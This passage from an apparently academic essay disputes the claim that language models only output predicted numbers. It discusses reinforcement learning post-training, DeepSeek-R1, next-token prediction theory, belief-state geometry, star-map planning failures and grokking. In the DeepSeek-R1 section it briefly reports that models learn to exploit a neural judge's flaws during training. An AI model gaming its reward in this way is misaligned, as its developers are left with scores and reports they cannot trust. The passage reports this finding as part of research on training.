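Someone can reject strong emergence and still call a capability emergent in this sense. We can use fluid dynamics to describe a wave without assuming that water has new powers, and every molecule in the wave still moves as the laws for molecules require. Similarly, a network's parameters and input could determine every output, and a much shorter description in other terms could also predict what the network does. Whether such a description exists is an empirical question about each network, and we can't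 answer it just by noting that the output is numeric.

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tried to measure this kind of emergence in a network that only predicts numbers. It has 500 units with fixed random connections and receives data from simulated chaotic systems. Training adjusts a layer of ten numbers that summarises the units' activity and from which the network predicts its next input. Their measure is, in outline:

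Ψ = information the summary carries about its own next state − total information the individual units carry about that state

A positive Ψ would be sufficient for emergence. Ψ stayed negative throughout training, partly because summing over the units counts shared information many times, so the researchers looked at how Ψ changed. It fell during about the first ten passes through the training data, then rose until training ended. When they scrambled the order of the target values, Ψ fell in the same way but did not recover.

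Rajpal and Goodman also varied the settings of the fixed part of the network and measured how far the summary became independent of them. That change was half complete after about 8 passes, but the rise in Ψ took about 40 to get that far. These trends come from one small kind of network and fall short of the threshold for emergence. Still, Kim's description fits this network exactly and would have fitted equally well if Ψ had never risen.

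## Whether the outputs are predictions and the training is error minimisation

Rajpal and Goodman's small network predicts numbers in the ordinary sense, because training reduces the difference between its forecasts and what happens. In steps 2 and 3 of the argument, Kim extends this description to every network, claiming that the raw output consists of numbers and that the capacity to produce them comes from error minimisation. Calling a present-day chatbot's output "numeric" is true but uninformative, and "prediction" and "error" describe only part of its training.

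### Numbers, words and commands

Step 2 is true of every digital computer. A word processor, a camera and a payroll program all output numbers, which become letters, pixels or wages through a mapping and through how people and machines use them. The number 65 is a capital A in a text file and a dark grey dot in a greyscale picture. A language model's output describes a protein if engineers pair its vocabulary with amino acids instead of pieces of words. Its text can also be a command when they pass it to another program instead of a screen. Lin describes systems that treat a model's output as a database query or an action in an environment, and add the result to the next prompt.

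A chip holds voltages, and engineers decided which range counts as 0 and which as 1, so numbers aren't the lowest level either. If a word is really just a number under an interpretation, then by the same reasoning the number is really just a voltage under an interpretation. Kim's "brute-fact point of view" is therefore one description among several, and preferring it requires a reason.

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that this need for a reason leads to a regress. They reply to the view that a language model is only a number cruncher by pointing out that engineers adjusted its weights according to how well it predicted tokens, which makes it a token predictor. But post-training adjusts the same weights according to how well the model answers questions, gives advice or keeps an agreeable tone, so if optimisation for a task justifies calling the model a token predictor, it also justifies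 calling it a question answerer.

They illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. After children began to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as a toy, which made it one. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company has barely changed the basic product, so Grzankowski and colleagues judge that it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers kept optimising them for their new uses.

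The verdict on WD-40 shows a limit of the argument, since those who make it admit that WD-40 lubricates well. Its design history may settle what it is for, but someone with a squeaky hinge wants to know what it can do, and Step 4 is also about capability. By the same verdict, a base model that translated well would still be just a token predictor, because nobody had optimised it for translation. Two networks with identical parameters, and therefore identical behaviour, would be classified differently if one came from pretraining alone and the other from long tuning as a translator. It is also unclear how many colours the manufacturer had to add to the cleaner before it became a toy.

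The argument works against anyone who relies on training history, as Kim does. A network with random parameters also turns data into numbers, so only its training can justify calling the output a "prediction". If so, all of the training counts, including the part after pretraining.

### Learning from rewards

The word "prediction" fits pretraining, because the text contains a next token that the model can get right or wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response, and a program or a person then scores it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a series of actions, in which the model chooses each next token given the text so far and the reward usually comes at the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists possible rewards for reasoning tasks, such as correctness, the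 share of tests that a program passes, or the validity of a proof, none of which specifies a token that the model should have produced.

The two kinds of training change the parameters in related ways. In outline:

pretraining: change = step size × gradient of log p(observed token)

reinforcement learning (the "policy gradient"): change = step size × average of [reward × gradient of log p(response)]

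Moving the parameters along the gradient of log p raises the probability p fastest. The policy gradient uses responses the model has just produced and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward.

The three-token model from the earlier worked example gave its tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In one case, the training text contains the second token. In the other, there is no training text, and a grader gives the first token a reward of 0 and the second and third a reward of 1, because either is acceptable.

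| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Change in score when the text contains the second token | −0.67 | +0.76 | −0.09 |
| Average change in score when the second and third tokens earn a reward | −0.22 | +0.16 | +0.06 |

Pretraining lowers the third token's score because the author didn't write it, no matter how good a continuation it would have been. Training on the reward raises the scores of both acceptable tokens.

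If the grader accepts only one response, the policy gradient points in the same direction as the pretraining gradient but is smaller. It equals the pretraining gradient multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to that response. For a response that the model would produce once in a billion attempts, the policy gradient is almost zero, whereas the pretraining gradient is large. Training on rewards therefore works only if the model sometimes produces a rewarded response, while pretraining can teach it from text it would never have written.

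Reward training also changes what the probabilities mean. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small base model with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. In 16 responses, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model produced 3.2 and consistently started with "Alright, I have this problem". This would be a poor forecast of how people begin their solutions, so the probability of "Alright" is better understood as the rate at which the model will produce that word. One could still say that the model predicts its own next token, but only in a sense broad enough to include a loaded die predicting its next throw.

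### A large-scale example

The Chinese company DeepSeek described such training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model, without first training the model on worked solutions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question. Fixed rules gave one reward for a correct final answer, or for a program that passed its tests, and another for placing the reasoning between the required markers. Nothing scored the content of the reasoning. The developers did not use a neural network to judge these tasks, because they had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws during large-scale training.

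The training method compares each response with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the format reward. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, with a small penalty for moving far from an earlier version of the model. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the average, so the question provides no reward signal.

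As R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts gave 86.7%. The model also wrote longer responses, checked its work more and tried more alternatives, although the reward did not cover these behaviours.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, R1, the developers added supervised training on example conversations and another round of reinforcement learning, in which neural networks did some of the judging. Unlike the chatbot, the network that judged helpfulness does predict a number. The developers trained it on 66,000 pairs of responses to output a preference score.

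Kim could reply that there is still an error to minimise. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reward as based on the "correctness of final predictions against ground-truth answers". This reply is fair for competition mathematics, where the final answer is right or wrong. But the thousands of tokens before the answer have no correct version to match. A programming task often has no single right program either, because many different programs would pass its tests.

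### Whether rewards add abilities

Step 3 might still hold if reinforcement learning only brought out abilities the model had already learned in pretraining. Error minimisation would then be the source of every ability, and rewards would merely select among them.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeded. The reward-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its reward-trained version at 128 attempts.

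Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved, to rule out lucky guesses, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the reward-trained model's responses, though this check used only two problems. They concluded that training with rewards makes existing reasoning more reliable but narrows its range. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, widened the range.

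However, success within many attempts is a generous test. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256, but nobody who needed an answer would rely on it. If a capability means reliable success, training that raises the success rate from 1% to 80% creates one, even if the model could already produce every step of the solution. The results of Yue and colleagues concern where those steps come from, and don't establish that rewards add no capabilities.

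An experiment by Clay and colleagues also suggests that models already have much of the ability that training on rewards seems to add. They gave a mathematics-oriented model random rewards on a narrow set of problems, and its scores still rose. Random rewards contain no information about errors, so the researchers attribute the gain to responses that the model already favoured. Similar training cut a different model's accuracy on school mathematics from 86% to about 32%.

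ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reached the opposite conclusion to Yue's group. According to the summary in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), it found that prolonged reinforcement learning can make a model solve problems that its base model failed under extensive sampling. The usual method has difficulty with such problems because the model earns no reward when every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this obstacle and argues that a curriculum, a planned choice of training problems, can overcome it.

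Clay and colleagues tried partial credit instead. One model solved an AIME problem about 4% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10%, while rewarding intermediate steps raised it to 92%. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could already solve the problem, since 4% is about five successes in the 128 test attempts, but Clay and colleagues present the result as learning beyond the base model. When they first suppressed the answer until the model never produced it, neither kind of reward brought it back.

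Abdulsalam and colleagues provide better evidence of something new, because they could check every step of their artificial task. Its rules replace strings of letters with single letters, for example "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They trained a small transformer from scratch on single steps, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given letter. On hard problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed the response length limit. The pretrained model failed every problem at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts. After reward training, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine rules, for example by rewriting "bae" as "a" in one step, and it reused these shortcuts on other problems.

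They also tried rejection fine-tuning, which keeps a model's successful responses and trains on them by ordinary next-token prediction. This is error minimisation in the strict sense, and in this experiment it did worse than reinforcement learning, which is not. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it made many invalid shortcuts. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every step of a successful response, including the bad ones. Reinforcement learning also makes failed responses less likely, which reduces the invalid steps that are common among them.

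The main result also held for a language model with 4 billion parameters on the task of simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved these problems even in 1,024 attempts, though it might have solved more with a higher length limit, so perhaps it lacked only the shortcut. On 7 of 9 suitable circuits, the trained model also correctly used a simplification that the training had neither demonstrated nor required. In the letter task, shortcuts appeared reliably only when the pretraining data contained enough consecutive reductions.

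Zhang and colleagues looked for the difference in ordinary mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning had raised their small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then generated answers with the base model, but used the reward-trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain. When they only made the base model begin with "Alright", accuracy was 13.2%.

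The base model generated 96% of the tokens, so much of the competence evidently came from pretraining. But the inserted tokens changed what came after them, and the responses became nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Sampling that more strongly favoured the base model's likeliest responses brought no consistent gain on these problems, so the rewards did more than make those responses even more likely.

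Leading developers also disagree about how much prediction contributes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, supports step 3, arguing that the other methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

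The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) reports figures Anthropic released in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better, with a loss of 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

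Ivanov's estimate for models with public parameters falls between the two positions. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* finds that, with the base model's predictive quality held constant, capability scores still rise about 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (95% interval 35% to 75%). Training on rewards may not account for all of that rise, because post-training can also include imitation of stronger models, which is next-token prediction.

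### If every kind of optimisation counts

A deflationist can give up the strict sense of "prediction" and reply that reinforcement learning is still numerical optimisation. If we define the error as the gap between the reward and its highest possible value, raising the average reward is the same as lowering the average error. The mathematics is correct, and the training still uses gradients and backpropagation.

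This reply makes the argument less informative, however, because "error" now means only scoring lower than one might have, rather than being wrong about something. Step 3 is then true of any program whose settings someone has tuned to improve a score, such as a traffic-light controller with timings tuned to reduce delays, or a program that adjusts the shape of a wing to reduce drag. The description fits these programs as well as it fits a chatbot, and it doesn't explain what any of them can do. Step 4 also loses most of its content, because the capability is now just outputting numbers that score well. The description leaves out what earns a good score, which is different for traffic, wings and conversation.

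Kim could instead keep the strict sense and limit step 3 to pretraining. Step 3 would then hold for base models but be incomplete for chatbots that were also trained on rewards.

### The network and the system in use

Even a complete training history describes only the network. Lin separates the training objective from the deployed system, which can include standing instructions, a decoding policy, tools and stored documents. One of his examples is GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases without changing the model itself. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

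Kim could fairly answer that the databases hold the facts, so the extra ability belongs to the system and not to the network. Still, the network must write the right query, and the query works as a command whether or not it is also a good forecast of text. Legal disputes usually concern the system as well. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. The ruling fits Kim's advice to look for the people behind a system, but one can defend it on the ground that the airline deployed the chatbot, without any premise about numbers.

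The separation also matters for Kim's remark that a trained network can go on "learning" from new data. A deployed chatbot can use new information even though its parameters normally stay fixed. Lin explains that a product can hold information in three places: the model's parameters, the text the model is currently processing, and external stores such as logs and user profiles.

If a user explains that "blick" means a blue brick, a chatbot may use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. The network's parameters don't change, and nothing computes a loss. In a new conversation the definition is gone, unless the product has saved it and adds it to the prompt. Training gave the network the ability to pick up a word like this, but picking it up involves no error minimisation. Tracing an output back to people therefore requires finding out whether the information came from the developer's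 training, a company's stored records or the user's own message.

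## What a network must learn in order to predict well

Suppose step 3 of Kim's argument is right about pretraining, so that minimising error produces all of a base model's abilities. We can then ask what a network must be like to have low error. The mathematics of the loss partly answers this, and experiments on small networks show how far training gets in practice.

### The best possible predictor

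Suppose that in some body of text, token A follows a certain context 70% of the time and token B follows it 30% of the time. If a model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average cross-entropy loss in that context is

loss = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to A | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The loss is lowest when the output matches the true frequencies. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that the expected loss reaches its minimum only if the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities in every context. The remaining loss of 0.61 is the entropy of the choice, which measures how uncertain the text itself is at that point. Even a perfect predictor therefore has a loss above zero on most text.

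The same holds for whole documents, since their probabilities are products of token probabilities. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, use this to show that for documents of n tokens

n × average loss per token = entropy of the documents + D

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution of whole documents is from the true one, and it is zero only if the two are the same. A model with the lowest possible next-token loss would therefore write every kind of document as often as it occurs in the source. If 2% of the source documents were sonnets, 2% of the model's documents would be sonnets, with the same rhyme schemes. Producing one token at a time doesn't limit what such a model can write.

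Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the chain-rule defence and point out that it shows only that a suitable predictor exists. Real predictors make mistakes, which can add up. With a 1% chance of a wrong token at each step, a 200-token text has about an 87% chance of containing at least one error.

### Why a successful test could lower the loss

Cao and Vempala also prove a theorem about models that don't reach the overall minimum. It concerns recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers as its memory. They consider tests that take a passage and the k tokens after it and return 1 or 0. For example, a test might return 1 if a sum is wrong. The test's advantage is how much more often it returns 1 on the model's continuations than on real ones.

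According to the theorem, minimising next-token loss over networks of a suitable size produces a model against which no test of bounded size and running time has more than a small advantage. The proof uses a technique called boosting.

1. Suppose that a model gets 20% of its sums wrong, while the training text contains only correct ones. A test that returns 1 for wrong sums has an advantage of 0.2.
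2. Multiply the probability of every continuation with a wrong sum by e^(−0.2), about 0.82, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. The share of wrong sums falls to 17%, and every correct continuation becomes about 4% more probable.
3. This lowers the loss, since the training text contains only correct continuations. In general, an advantage of α makes it possible to lower the loss per token by at least α²/4k.
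4. A slightly larger recurrent network can do the reweighting itself, by going through every possible continuation of k tokens.
5. So if a test has a large advantage against the best network of one size, the best network of the next size has a clearly lower loss. The loss starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so this can happen at only a limited number of sizes.

With two tokens in the vocabulary, k = 10 and a permitted advantage of 0.1, there are at most about 2,770 such sizes. Cao and Vempala pick a size at random from a range of ten times that many, which gives them at least a 90% chance of avoiding such sizes without having to know or build any of the tests.

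This result bears directly on Kim's step 4. A model that satisfies the theorem outputs only probabilities, but it gets short sums right about as often as its training text does, if a small network can check them. The theorem guarantees only that the model's output resembles its training text, so if 5% of the sums in that text were wrong, the model would get about 5% wrong as well.

The theorem doesn't cover transformers. Cao and Vempala assume that training finds the minimum loss for each network size, which gradient descent may not do. They also define the loss over the whole source of text and leave open how large a sample training would need. The required network size grows moderately with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document, but the running time in their construction grows exponentially with k. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are 1,024 continuations of length 10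 and more than 10¹⁵ of length 50.

### Keeping track of a hidden source

Cao and Vempala's theorem describes only a network's output. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues studied the internal workings of small transformers. They trained the transformers on artificial data sources, for which they could calculate what an ideal predictor would keep track of.

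Shai and colleagues give the example of a source that cycles through three stages. It produces a 0, then a 1, then either digit with equal probability. A reader who begins at an unknown point sees the digits but not the stage. To predict as well as possible, the reader must assign a probability to each stage and revise these probabilities after every digit. Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities a belief state, a technical term that doesn't imply a mind.

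If the first digit is a 1, it came either from the "1" stage or from the random stage. The "1" stage always produces a 1 and the random stage does so half the time, so the "1" stage is twice as likely. The next stage is therefore "random" with probability 2/3 and "0" with probability 1/3. The table continues the calculation.

| Digits so far | Next stage is "0" | Next stage is "1" | Next stage is "random" | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after it is 0 |
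|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But a predictor that treated the two cases alike would do worse one step later, because after "0, 1" the digit after next is certain to be 0. Minimising the loss over a whole sequence therefore requires distinguishing between cases that have the same next-token probabilities. A recurrent network has to hold this distinction in its memory, because it has no other access to earlier text. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so for transformers Shai and colleagues treated the claim as a hypothesis to test.

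The first experiment used a source with three hidden states and three tokens. When plotted in a triangle, its belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers at the transformer's last layer to the correct belief states. The map's output showed the same fractal, which became clearer as the transformer trained. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the other 80%, but not when they shuffled which belief state belonged to which text.

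Another source produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured how far apart the network's internal states were for different texts. These distances closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched those between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that it didn't need for its next output. This information was spread across several layers, and the last layer didn't contain all of it.

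The experiments show that one can read the belief states off the network, but not that the network uses them. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. In small transformers, attention carries out a version of the updating rule, restricted by what attention can compute. The sources in the 2024 experiments had only three to five hidden states. Natural language would have far too many belief states for a network to store in this form, so the network would have to compress them.

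A low loss doesn't determine the form of the internal representation either. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-digit source perfectly without linearly encoding the belief states.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers learn factored representations* that the form of a network's representation also depends on inductive bias. They combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes into single tokens, so that nothing in the data marked the five parts. Tracking all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The transformers used about 11, even when they had room for all 242.

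The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which made separate tracking less accurate. The networks still settled on about ten dimensions early in training. When the noise was heavy, they later used more dimensions, which recovered some of the lost accuracy. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, though less consistently.

### Learning from the text at hand

Riechers and colleagues argue that a network pretrained on text from mixed sources will inevitably learn some things from context, as when a chatbot picks up the word "blick" during a conversation.

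Suppose each training text records the flips of one coin, drawn from a bag with equal numbers of two kinds. One kind lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. Before the first flip, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. After one head it is 0.625, after two in a row 0.70 and after three 0.73, because each head makes it more likely that the coin is the first kind. A model that ignored earlier flips would have a loss of 0.69 at every position, while the best predictor's loss falls towards 0.56 as the text gets longer. Training that minimises the loss must therefore produce a fixed function whose predictions adapt to the coin being flipped.

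Riechers and colleagues calculated this fall in loss for several sources, and the transformers they trained came close to the calculated curves. One source was a coin drawn from a bag of many, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the limit of infinitely many coins, the best prediction after k heads in m flips is (k + 1)/(m + 2), so 7 heads in 10 flips give 0.67. The avoidable part of the loss is about 1/(2m), which halves each time the text doubles in length. When they gave such a network a fair coin, its predictions got worse at first, because a fair coin's first few flips often look biased.

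Researchers trained transformers and recurrent networks on filler text in which a sequence mentions either "Mr. Wonka" or "Mr. Dursley" throughout. Once one name had appeared, the networks confidently predicted it after the next "Mr." Both types of network reached nearly the same loss, though they must do so by different mechanisms.

Kim could welcome this result, because Riechers and colleagues deny that learning from context is "an exotic emergent property" and derive it from the loss, as step 3 would suggest. But their derivation also depends on the structure of the data. A network trained the same way on flips of a single kind of coin would learn nothing from context, although it too would output predicted numbers. The proof also covers only contexts of the kind found in training, so it doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will use "blick" correctly in a conversation unlike anything in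 the training text.

### Whether prediction requires knowledge of the subject

These results make an older, informal argument precise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting a token well requires understanding the reality behind it. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example "The Earth revolves around the ...". A model that gives "sun" a high probability there must have learned some grammar, some relations between meanings and a fact about astronomy.

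In lecture notes (*AI and humanity's long conversation*, 2026), the mathematician Geordie Williamson contrasts two harder cases. In the first, one word is hidden in a passage about a monkey named Genius that opens a 1909 algebra book, and a reader can only make a reasonable guess. In the second, the hidden token is the name of a point in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook. A mathematician can tell from the sentence that the token must name a point, but only someone who knows geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain which one. Williamson infers that a very good predictor necessarily has "some sort of understanding", and that this counts against the image of the stochastic parrot.

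The argument is sound if "understanding" means only that the prediction depends on the right features of the proof. But it applies only to predictors that are very good on the tokens that matter, and average loss is a poor measure of that. Suppose four points are possible and a model gives each the same probability. Its loss on that token is 1.39, while a geometer's is close to zero. If only one token in a thousand depends on geometry, their average losses differ by just 0.0014. A model can therefore come very close to the minimum loss without knowing the geometry, and in general, models with equal loss may have learned different things. A model could also predict this token because it had memorised the textbook, so the argument works only for a proof that is new to the model.

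Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Cao and Vempala consider the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A writer could easily produce sentences like this by multiplying two primes. A model that reads the product first has to recover the primes, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for large numbers on an ordinary computer.

If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no language model that runs in a reasonable time can reach the minimum loss on such text. A model could still lower its loss by learning that the factors are odd and have about half as many digits as the product. This limit doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, which allows exponential running time.

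### When training misses an easy solution

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task in which the necessary calculation is easy but next-token training fails to produce it. The model receives a star-shaped map with several arms, each a chain of numbered points leading out from the centre. The map is given as a shuffled list of connections, and the model has to write the path from the centre to the end of a given arm. Only the first step requires a decision, since every later point has just one connection leading outwards. A simple way to find the first step is to trace the path backwards from the goal.

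During ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier points when it predicts each new one, so it can get every point after the first step right by looking up the previous one in the list. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned this shortcut, only its errors on the first step can still train it to do the backward search. A search with even one wrong stage usually gives the wrong answer, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss.

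The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, which has a different design, on 200,000 maps until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, the networks chose the right arm about as often as they would by guessing, which is half the time with two arms. When the researchers started them on a random arm, they nearly always followed it to the end. Training on the same paths written backwards worked much better, even for networks trained from scratch, so these networks could learn the backward search.

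This failure is consistent with the theorems, because the networks had not reached the minimum loss on new maps. A network that guesses between two arms and then follows its choice perfectly has a loss of 0.69 on the first step and almost none afterwards. Its average loss is 0.14 over a path of 5 points and 0.014 over 50 points, while the minimum is zero. On long paths, the average loss would be close to the minimum even though the network would still choose the wrong arm half the time.

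Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training has similar trouble with other tasks that require planning, such as writing a story whose backstory must set up its resolution. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends their argument to simpler tasks. In one, a model has to name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but next-token training encourages the model to guess the second sibling from the first.

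*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes the general conclusion. Networks could learn the star task with standard methods after small changes, such as hiding or replacing some of the earlier points during training. Frydenlund attributes the original failure to excess help during training, which keeps the network from learning the search in smaller parts. The changes worked less well on larger maps.

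Huang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with two arms of five points in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026). With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used. When they trained the network to predict one additional token ahead, accuracy reached 100%, although the network still wrote its answers one token at a time. On maps that branch at every point, where the shortcut doesn't work, next-token training improved with more data or a larger network, which supports the view that the shortcut causes much of the trouble.

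Predicting further ahead also helped with other puzzles. On 3-SAT, a logic task, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the network learned to predict seven tokens ahead. On Countdown, which requires reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%.

Changing the data can help as well. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) reports that inserting future goals into the training text enabled a model with ordinary next-token training to solve longer star maps. The networks in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), trained with an added objective, solved close to 100% of the star maps of every shape tested.

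Kim's description fits both the networks that find the path and those that guess. Whether a network learned to plan depended on which errors counted in training and what information it had while predicting.

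## What low prediction error leaves undetermined

The networks that guessed on the star maps were clearly faulty because they failed on new maps. Kim's step 3 has a different problem when networks have equally low error but have learned different things. A model with the lowest possible loss on all text must match the true probabilities, but training measures the loss only on the training examples, and many different functions can fit those perfectly.

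### An addition table with most of the answers missing

Addition modulo 113 is ordinary addition, except that one subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 = 7. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 ordered pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7.

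A network can get all the training pairs right and still give any answer to the other 8,900 or so. Each of those answers has 113 possible values, so there are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to complete the table with zero error on the training pairs, and only one of them is addition.

Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022) that a network can change how it answers examples outside its training set long after its training error has almost vanished. Their main example was division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. The network got nearly all the training answers right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to get nearly everything right. They called this delayed success grokking.

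The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition behaved the same way. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100%.

### Addition by rotation

Hours on a 12-hour clock add modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. These add up to 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

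Nanda and colleagues found that their network does the same on circles with 113 positions. On a circle with frequency k, each unit is a turn of k × 360/113 degrees. The network represents a number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines two numbers with formulas from school trigonometry. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, then

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

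For each possible answer, with angle C, the last step computes

score = cos(A + B − C)

This equals 1 for the right answer and is lower for any other. But one circle isn't reliable. At frequency 14, each unit is a turn of 44.6 degrees, so eight units make 356.8 degrees, almost a full circle. An answer that is 8 too high therefore scores nearly as well as the right one. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from five frequencies. The table shows the result if all five count equally.

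| Frequency | Turn per unit | Score of the right answer | Score of an answer 8 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 44.6° | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 111.5° | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 130.6° | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 133.8° | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 165.7° | 1 | −0.42 |
| Total | | 5 | 1.40 |

Several findings support this account. Regular waves appear throughout the network's parameters and activity, and a sum of five cosine terms accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores. To test whether these patterns help produce the answers or are only a by-product, the researchers altered the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

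Once they knew the method, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network by removing the five frequencies from each and checking how much worse it did on the training pairs.

| Passes through the training data | Loss on training pairs | Loss on other pairs | What changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls quickly | High | It memorises the training answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High | The rotation method develops |
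| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

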